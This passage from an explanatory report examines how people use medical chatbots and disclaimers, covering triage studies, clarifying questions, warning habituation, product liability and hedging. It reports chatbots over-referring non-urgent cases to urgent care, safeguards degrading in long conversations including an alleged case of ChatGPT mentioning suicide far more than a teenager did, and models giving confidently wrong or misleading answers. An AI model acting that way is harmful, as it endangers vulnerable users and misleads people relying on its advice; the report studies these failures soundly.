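Bean and colleagues worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to the brain haemorrhage, and recruited 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use any source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital, as if they had encountered the problem at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

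| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They were worse at identifying the condition than people who used search tools, who were right more than 40% of the time. Senior author Adam Mahdi told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful.

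Users working with a model identified the condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. For the level of care, the gap was only about 12 points, because the models alone were already wrong in nearly 44% of cases. A user who passed on every relevant fact and followed the advice exactly would still often have chosen the wrong level of care. Mahdi summarized the problem as "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". The figures support him on diagnosis, but less so on where to go for help, which matters most for safety.

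The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes generated misleading or incorrect information. Mahdi said that people tend to reveal the facts gradually instead of all at once. The answers also depended heavily on single words, such as a mention of having returned from Saudi Arabia. AFP's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that at the later stages, participants struggled to interpret the options the chatbot offered, and some misunderstood or ignored its advice. The 30 conversations show that failures happen at every stage, but the sample is too small to determine which stage does the most harm.

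Developers often test medical chatbots with multiple-choice exams or with simulated patients played by a second language model. Bean and colleagues tried both, and neither predicted where real people would fail. A simulated patient is likely to give too much information, since it can supply the relevant facts from its script, whereas the real participants often left them out.

The trial is limited because its participants weren't ill. Someone who actually had the headache might describe it more vividly than someone reading about it, or might be in too much pain to type. The three models were also state of the art in late 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

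### Tests of newer models

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 60 written cases without human users. They varied details such as the patient's sex and race and what relatives had said, and collected 960 answers on a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of answers about problems that patients could have monitored at home, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment.

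The emergency figure comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care.

Irrelevant details could change the chatbot's behaviour as much as missing ones. In borderline cases, its recommendation shifted in 3.3% of ordinary versions and 13.3% of versions that mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms, although nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the acceptable range. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers about one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none after Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the same description.

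The test also required a single letter as an answer and forbade the chatbot to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other frontier models. With the original format, the models recommended too little care in 17% of answers. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's language and let the models answer in prose, and fell to 21% when they required a single letter in reply to those same messages. The prose answers that counted as failures all told the patient to be seen that day. Many added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a ketone test came back high or the patient couldn't do one. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

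The criticism of the 51.6% figure is fair, but conditional advice can still harm an untrained reader. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have. Each of these answers assumes that the user can take the measurement or recognise the symptom, and will act on the result. The physician judged whether the advice was sound, but not whether a frightened patient would carry it out correctly.

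Hua and colleagues tested whether models notice that a description is incomplete. They rebuilt 500 cases from real consultations and medical questions so that the patient's facts arrived in up to three instalments. After each instalment, the right response was to ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. They ran 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a held-out part of the set. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 19.0% of the time, and most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. An instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. GPT-5.5 did the classifying, and the rebuilt cases are probably tidier than real messages. Even so, a model that rarely asks for more information is still exposed to the "terrible headache" problem.

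### Asking before answering

The most encouraging result with lay users comes from an experiment on this point, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. In one version, as in most consumer chatbots, the user led the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with standard medical-history questions or with questions the model chose itself.

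The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that a participant later reported from a clinician. They included it 77.5% of the time when the chatbot asked the standard questions and 72.1% when it asked its own, but the difference was not statistically significant. The four questioning versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, and each was also more accurate when compared with it individually. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, though they couldn't ask their own questions.

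This is good evidence that a chatbot can repair the first two stages, at least for people who complete the interview. The accuracy figures cover only the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, a minority of the total, and some may have reported it wrongly. More importantly, Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot listed, while Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded and chose to do. A person can receive a correct list and still not seek the care they need, so the 77.5% and the 34.5% can't be compared directly.

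A chatbot's questions help only if people answer them, and that depends on where the questions appear. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which people discussed their own health questions with a series of Google prototypes. Eight of the first ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering, and all ten answered its questions. In the next study, the prototype gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One of the others took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

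Google then put the questions in the main column and the answer so far in a separate one. In a trial with 130 people, this version asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they had no clear preference when asked which chatbot they would use for a future topic. A company that bases its design on users' choices may therefore never adopt the version that asks clarifying questions.

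Telling a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably fix the problem either. Sayres and colleagues cite one experiment in which that instruction made models perform worse, and another in which models did much worse when they received facts over several turns rather than all at once. Questions can also dangerously delay help for someone who is having a stroke. The model's first question must therefore be one that would reveal an emergency, and if the user has already described one, the model should tell them to call for help before asking anything.

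### Putting the action first

Hua and colleagues give an example of an answer that is medically sensible but hard to use. In May 2026 they told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply began with advice to sit down, sip water and eat something light, followed by an instruction to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or if it came with any of a dozen other symptoms. After a paragraph on common causes, ChatGPT asked questions whose answers would have shown which advice applied, but a dizzy person would have had to read about 200 words to reach them. The researchers thought the right reply was those questions and a brief precaution.

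Instructing the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to recommend professional care in 4.8% of the cases that needed it, down from 28.8% without it. But its advice became clearer partly because it sent more people to the doctor, including people who didn't need to go or hadn't yet said enough. The rate at which it recommended professional care to these people rose from 34.1% to 48.0%.

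A more specific instruction may work better. In a small extension of their experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant then chose an acceptable level of care in 90.0% of cases, compared with 74.2% for its ordinary prose answers, though this was a single run.

Both experiments scored the text of the answer, so they tested the third stage but not the fourth. The fourth may be difficult, judging by Google's second study, in which participants scanned the long answers and missed the questions in them, yet told the researchers they valued the length.

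### Erring towards urgent care

If a model can't be right every time, it seems safer for it to err towards urgency. A missed emergency can kill, while a false alarm usually costs an afternoon and perhaps a bill. The results from Hua and colleagues give some idea of the price. These figures are for models that received the short instruction:

| | Urgent cases missed | Non-urgent cases sent to urgent care | Unnecessary advice to see a professional |
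|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms and 20 of them need urgent care (an invented proportion). At the test's error rates, GPT-5.5 would miss two of the 20 and send 162 other people to urgent care unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.7 would miss about three and send 81 unnecessarily. Choosing GPT-5.5, the more cautious model, would therefore mean roughly 100 extra false alarms for each additional urgent case caught. This estimate is rough because the test contained only 51 urgent cases, of which GPT-5.5 missed five and Claude Opus 4.7 missed seven.

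Saving one life may justify a hundred unnecessary hospital trips, but those trips also crowd emergency departments and delay care for patients who really need it. False alarms may also lead the chatbot to catch fewer emergencies later, if a person it has twice sent to hospital for indigestion ignores its third warning. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, but it would be useless because its users could have gone there without asking.

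More information can reduce both kinds of error at once. The models with the short instruction chose the right action 73.9% of the time when they had all of the patient's facts, compared with 58.4% across all stages of the same cases. Part of that gap reflects a different mix of cases at the final stage, but it still suggests that a chatbot should try asking for more information before sending more people to hospital.

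### Long conversations

Asking questions makes conversations longer, and a model's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI said this amid a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The suit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did.

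It is hard for a user to catch this failure because the change is gradual and each reply follows naturally from the one before. The person who most needs the safeguard may also be in no state to notice that it has gone, so the fix has to be made in the system.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In October it retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards. The technology site The Decoder also reports OpenAI's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations.

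Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described training that teaches the model to interpret a request in light of earlier warning signs. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about serious risks in earlier conversations so that ChatGPT can use that context in later ones. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

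OpenAI says safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. If the first figure means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the rate before the update can't have been higher than about 67%. That is far below the 95% from October, so the two tests must have differed greatly, and a reader can't tell which better reflects real conversations. OpenAI designed the May conversations to emulate high-risk situations, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated users were a poor guide to real ones. The May update covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it doesn't protect a user whose headache gets worse over a forty-message conversation.

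## Manuals and standing warnings

Text is the cheapest protection a maker can add to a product. A page in a manual or a line under a chat box costs almost nothing and doesn't slow anyone down. Machine designers treat such information as a last resort, after safe design and guards, but consumer software often depends on it heavily. A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a standing warning, a general notice that stays the same whatever the system outputs or does. Researchers were studying software warnings long before chatbots became popular, and their results give a fair idea of how many errors such a line can help users catch.

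### From noticing to acting

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) uses a model by the psychologist Michael Wogalter to break a person's response to a warning into steps. The person has to notice the warning, attend to it long enough to read it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk and act. If one step fails, the later ones make no difference.

Take the hypothetical painkiller chatbot again, whose answers all end with a line about checking the packet. Suppose half of its users notice the line and read it, 60% of those understand what to compare, 70% of those believe that it applies to the answer in front of them, and half of those get up and find the packet. (These shares are invented.) The line then works for about one user in ten:

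$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.105$$

Out of 100,000 dangerous answers, the line would stop at most 10,500, and fewer if some people checked the packet and still missed the error. If the maker rewrote the line so that every reader understood it, that maximum would rise to 17,500, and at least 82,500 would still get through. All four shares would have to be about 95% to reach the 80% catch rate that the maker needed for its claim of at most 20,000 harms.

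Each share counts only the people who got past the step before, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. It may still overstate the benefit of improving one step. People who notice a warning only after the maker doubles its size are probably less interested in it than those who noticed the small version, so a smaller share of them may act on it.

People have to remember what they read in a manual. A driver may read about a car's limits at home and need the information months later, when a stopped vehicle appears ahead. The manual also has to contain the right information, and Ford's manual left out the 65 mph cut-off.

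### Permission screens and terms of service

Early versions of Android, Google's phone software, listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. The permissions might include reading text messages or using the camera, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

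In each group, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of those the researchers watched, another 42% knew about the list but didn't look at it, and 42% didn't know it existed. The survey also included three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 3% of people answered all three correctly, and the average score was 21%, though the marking was strict and about half of the answers were at least partly correct. The screen was also misleading. It put the permission to make phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought the app could charge their credit card as knew it could place calls.

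These figures can replace part of the invented chain with real numbers. About 17.5% of the survey group said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app, and those people got 30% of the answers right. Multiplying the two suggests that people both looked at a permission and fully understood it only about 5% of the time. This estimate doesn't account for whether they believed what they read or acted on it.

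Still, five of the 25 people could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing about permissions in reviews, which 22 of the 25 consulted before choosing an app.

Two people in the observed group had never read the permission screen because they mistook it for terms of use, which hardly anyone reads. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and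 98% missed that clause. If a maker states a safety limit only in its terms of service, a safety case should assume that no user knows about it.

### How warnings fade

Three of the ten people who knew about Android's permission list but skipped it told Felt and colleagues that they used to look at it. About 90% of apps triggered the list at that time, so these people may have become habituated to it.

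People habituate to a stimulus without deciding to ignore it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain that the brain forms a model of a stimulus on first exposure and automatically compares later stimuli with it. When they match, the brain suppresses its response. In the brain scans that Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues describe in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, and it kept falling after that.

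Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed the message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The others would presumably have missed a warning about a real danger in a familiar box.

Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment to find out how fast this happens in ordinary life. Every weekday, participants downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store that seemed unconnected to the researchers. They saw about five permission warnings a day, roughly a third of which listed a permission the researchers had invented to sound risky. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw a different design each time, with changes such as a new colour, a symbol or an animation.

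At first, both groups turned down 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group with the unchanging warning turned down only 55%, while the group with the changing warning still turned down 76%. In a separate brain-scanning experiment, attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

Nothing bad happened to the people who installed risky apps, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. That conclusion would be reasonable, and it differs from habituation. But it can't explain the gap between the groups, because installing the apps was equally harmless for both. The result also shows that testing a warning only once can overstate how well it works over time. A test of the unchanging warning on the first day alone would have found a catch rate of 87%.

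Users are likely to stop noticing a warning line under a chat box even sooner. It never changes or interrupts them, and a regular user may have it on the screen thousands of times without noticing any harm. Prompts to approve an agent's actions at least require a click, although people tire of those too.

### Browser warnings that most people heeded

Some software warnings work much better than this. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Firefox and Chrome browsers to see how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in May and June 2013. Laboratory studies had suggested that most people ignored such warnings, but in one of those studies, over 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them to click past. In everyday browsing, most people heeded five of the six types:

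| Share of warnings that people clicked past | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may contain malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The connection may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost never false alarms, so the figures are close to catch rates. Firefox's malware warning stopped nearly 93% of the visits that triggered it.

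A browser's security warning differs from a standing warning in that it appears only when the browser detects a problem with the page a person is trying to open. It fills the window, so the person can't reach the page without responding to it. Heeding it takes one click and no knowledge of computer security.

Chrome's warning about insecure connections was the least effective, probably in part because of false alarms and repetition. It appeared when the browser could not verify a website's identity, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection but often means that the website's owner has set it up badly. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Chrome's users clicked past the most common error 82% of the time and did so more quickly than for expired security certificates, which they clicked past 57% of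 the time. Comparing the two browsers exaggerates the difference in their users' behaviour, because a person who visited one trusted site nine times could count as nine clicks in Chrome and only one in Firefox.

Knowing more about computers didn't reliably help. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked past Firefox's warning about fake sites 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. The pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warning. Offering an explanation also made little difference, since people opened "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's insecure-connection warnings.

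Google later redesigned that warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced its technical language with one short sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the layout, they tested three versions on people using early releases of Chrome:

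| Version | Share of warnings that people heeded |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design | 58.3% |

The new wording alone raised the share of people who heeded the warning by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design added another 26. When Google released the full redesign to the public, that share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Most people saw this warning no more than once a month, which may be why its effect didn't fade.

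People hardly understood the new warning any better than the old one. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or put malware on the computer. With the new text, 49% answered correctly, up from 38% with the old text but no better than chance. Wogalter's steps don't explain this result, because many more people acted safely without understanding the danger, which they could do by pressing the most obvious button.

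Felt and colleagues were disappointed because they had wanted people to make an informed choice. They also couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so the extra 25 points don't measure how much harm the redesign prevented. Still, a warning that works for people who don't understand it is very useful for untrained users.

A chatbot's standing notice has no equivalent of the blue button. To heed it, a person has to decide which part of the answer to check, find a better source, and judge which is right. The parent reading about the dose for a feverish child may not be able to do any of this.

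### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people catch an AI's errors while using it for a task. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and relying on it in the end, which researchers often confuse. People may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it without finding the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so they can't show at which step a warning failed.

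General warnings that the AI may be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. The evidence is limited, since only three of the 18 studies in the review's table tested such a warning or disclaimer. In one, a message about AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning almost identical to the one ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, the researchers presented an argument for the other and attributed it to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis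 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

The title claims more than the experiment can support. The students rarely took the AI's advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, as the results are compatible with a warning that halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The experiment therefore measured the AI's influence, not how often students caught its errors.

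Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more favourable result from an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had chosen to be often wrong, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it, because the AI might lack information about the person's situation. A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw advice with the final answer left out.

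On the logic questions, the reminder did best. These figures cover the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Plain advice | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the advice was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. Only the reminder, out of the three interventions, significantly improved the ratio, though not on the jar task. People's final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

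The two experiments are compatible. In both, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so that can't explain the difference. Without any warning, Bo and colleagues' participants accepted more than half of the wrong advice on the logic questions, which left plenty of room for improvement, whereas the medical students changed their minds only about 15% of the time. The reminder also told people why the advice might not fit and what to do about it. Luck may also have played a part, since one result at p = 0.04 isn't very surprising with three interventions and two tasks.

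Neither experiment included people who had been seeing the same notice for months. Bo and colleagues' participants finished in about ten minutes and saw the reminder only four times, too few to get very used to it. The researchers doubted that the effect would last and suggested that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants had also already worked out their own answers, while someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has no other answer to rely on.

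People who saw the reminder still accepted 44% of the wrong advice that contradicted their own answer, so many errors would get through even if the benefit lasted. That figure excludes people who had already made the same mistake as the AI, and the reminder is unlikely to have helped them notice it. A safety case should not rely on a standing notice to catch errors until the maker has measured its effect on people who have used the product for some time.

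A manual could help more if it described specific weaknesses. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task. But Blanchard and colleagues also point out that companies undermine their own disclaimers by advertising the same product as reliable. A user who has just seen the advertisement has some reason to treat the disclaimer as a formality.

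### Ignored warnings in court

A warning that prevents few accidents may still protect the company that wrote it. American judges often consult the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. A 1965 comment in the second Restatement of Torts allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it. If the product was safe for anyone who followed the warning, it was not defective.

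The assumption that people read and follow warnings conflicts with most of the evidence on how they behave with consumer software. It is easier to defend as a rule about who should pay for harm. Someone who ignores a clear warning has taken a risk, and if the seller has to pay for the result, careful buyers will share the cost through higher prices. The assumption can also help an injured person, because when a seller gave no adequate warning, many courts presume that the buyer would have followed one.

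The commentary to the third Restatement, which covered product liability in 1998, says instead that warnings are not a substitute for a reasonably safe design, partly because users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow them. A seller generally can't leave a significant part of a risk to a warning if it could reasonably have removed that risk through design. The line about the packet might have been enough to defend the painkiller chatbot under the older rule, but under the later one a court would also ask whether the company could reasonably have blocked answers above the maximum dose. State courts may follow either version.

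A federal jury in Miami considered a similar question about Tesla's Autopilot in August 2025. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and reached for it while Autopilot was on. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla had told the driver to stay attentive, and it blamed him for the crash. The jury held him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

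The verdict shows that a company can be held liable even if it gave the driver instructions. It doesn't show whether a better warning would have helped Tesla's defence, because the plaintiffs argued both that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately. The case also involved two people who had never agreed to supervise anything, and Tesla's warnings could protect them only if the driver obeyed.

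The best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned a much smaller loss. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after buying the ticket. He could not, and another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, a British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held Air Canada responsible for the misleading information. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more accurate than another.

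Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. The case partly supports that view, since correct information elsewhere on the site didn't protect the airline from liability. But it was a small claim for negligent misrepresentation, not a product liability case, and it didn't settle whether a clear notice beside the chatbot's answer would have changed the outcome.

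The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules continue to cover earlier ones. According to its recitals, the explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, and reasonably foreseeable use can include misuse, such as when a machine's user loses concentration. A maker would therefore find it hard to argue that the law does not protect inattentive users.

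The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. Under the recitals, information is not a product, so a chatbot company could argue that its software worked properly but supplied a wrong fact. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a parent for their child, a court will have to decide whether the software was defective or the answer was only bad information.

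## Disclosure at the moment of use

In-context disclosure depends on what the system has just said or on the user's situation, so it could help a user tell wrong answers from right ones. If a chatbot adds "I'm not sure about this dose" to one answer in twenty, the user knows which answer to check. A disclaimer under the chat box can't do this because it appears with every answer.

The most effective browser warnings were disclosures of this kind, and they were almost never false alarms. A chatbot has no list of its wrong answers to check. If it is no more likely to attach a disclosure to a wrong answer than to a right one, its disclosures help users spot errors no better than a permanent warning would.

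### Wording that expresses uncertainty

Language models seldom hedge unless a developer makes them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to give decisive answers with little hedging. It also cites Harsha and colleagues (2023), in whose study models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

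*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of wording a hedge. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One of these groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

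| Share of questions people got right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the question right, so the last column shows how often each group with the AI caught its wrong answers. Out of 100,000 wrong answers, people would accept about 67,000 if the AI didn't hedge and 52,000 if it hedged in the first person. People without the AI did better on these questions than any group that had it, and first-person hedges closed slightly less than half of the gap between them and the group whose AI didn't hedge.

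It is tempting to conclude that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear", but the evidence for that is weak. Only the first-person wording significantly improved overall accuracy compared with no hedges, yet the difference between the two wordings was not itself significant. An exploratory breakdown complicates the picture further. Because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, some wrong answers had one and some didn't:

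| Wrong answers that people caught | Without a hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge made more difference to how people judged the answer it came with. People who saw first-person hedges were more sceptical even of unhedged answers, and less willing to use the system in future. Part of the first-person effect may therefore have been a general distrust of the system, which is what a standing warning is meant to create. These estimates are imprecise, but a company would have a commercial reason to avoid wording that makes people less willing to use its product.

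Where the hedges appear probably matters more than how they are worded. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI chooses one and places it on a board the person can't see. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges from the game and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. Different groups saw different messages from the AI:

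| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The description alone helped them a lot, because they could compare it with what the player had asked for. Hedges on wrong moves helped even more, but the researchers had used the correct answers to place them, which no real product can do. When the researchers placed hedges using GPT-4.1's reported uncertainty instead, people rejected slightly more wrong moves than with the description alone, but also many more right ones. In these exchanges, the model's reported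 uncertainty identified its errors no better than chance.

On a larger set of exchanges, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all did somewhat better than chance. A rule that added a hedge whenever a model's uncertainty was above its median would have flagged 57 to 68% of wrong moves, but also 41 to 48% of right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong (an invented figure), and hedges 60% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones. It would hedge 30 wrong answers and about 428 right ones. About one in 15 hedged answers would be wrong, compared with one in 20 of all answers, so users would have little reason to heed the hedges.

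The models became less certain when the player's instructions were vague. But when Poelitz and colleagues added similar-looking pieces, the models made many more mistakes and became only slightly less certain, because they chose a lookalike almost as confidently as the right piece. A chatbot that confuses two diseases with similar symptoms could fail in the same way. The percentages come from a game with nothing at stake and won't carry over to medical advice, but any product that hedges also has to decide when to hedge.

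### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A hedge gives people a reason to doubt an answer but no way to check it. Explanations and links to sources might help them check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 American adults, who answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time.

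| How often people agreed with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both, as they usually do in AI search tools, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone.

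An explanation is a poor check because it comes from the same model as the answer and sounds just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that users may mistake a polished style for reliability. A link leads to evidence outside the model, but it only helps if somebody opens it, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still got the question right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The links may not explain that difference, because people who open them may be more careful anyway.

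The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. If a chatbot's links don't support its claims, they may make a wrong answer more believable to people who don't open them. Even in this experiment, when the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people were more confident in their own final answers if they had seen links.

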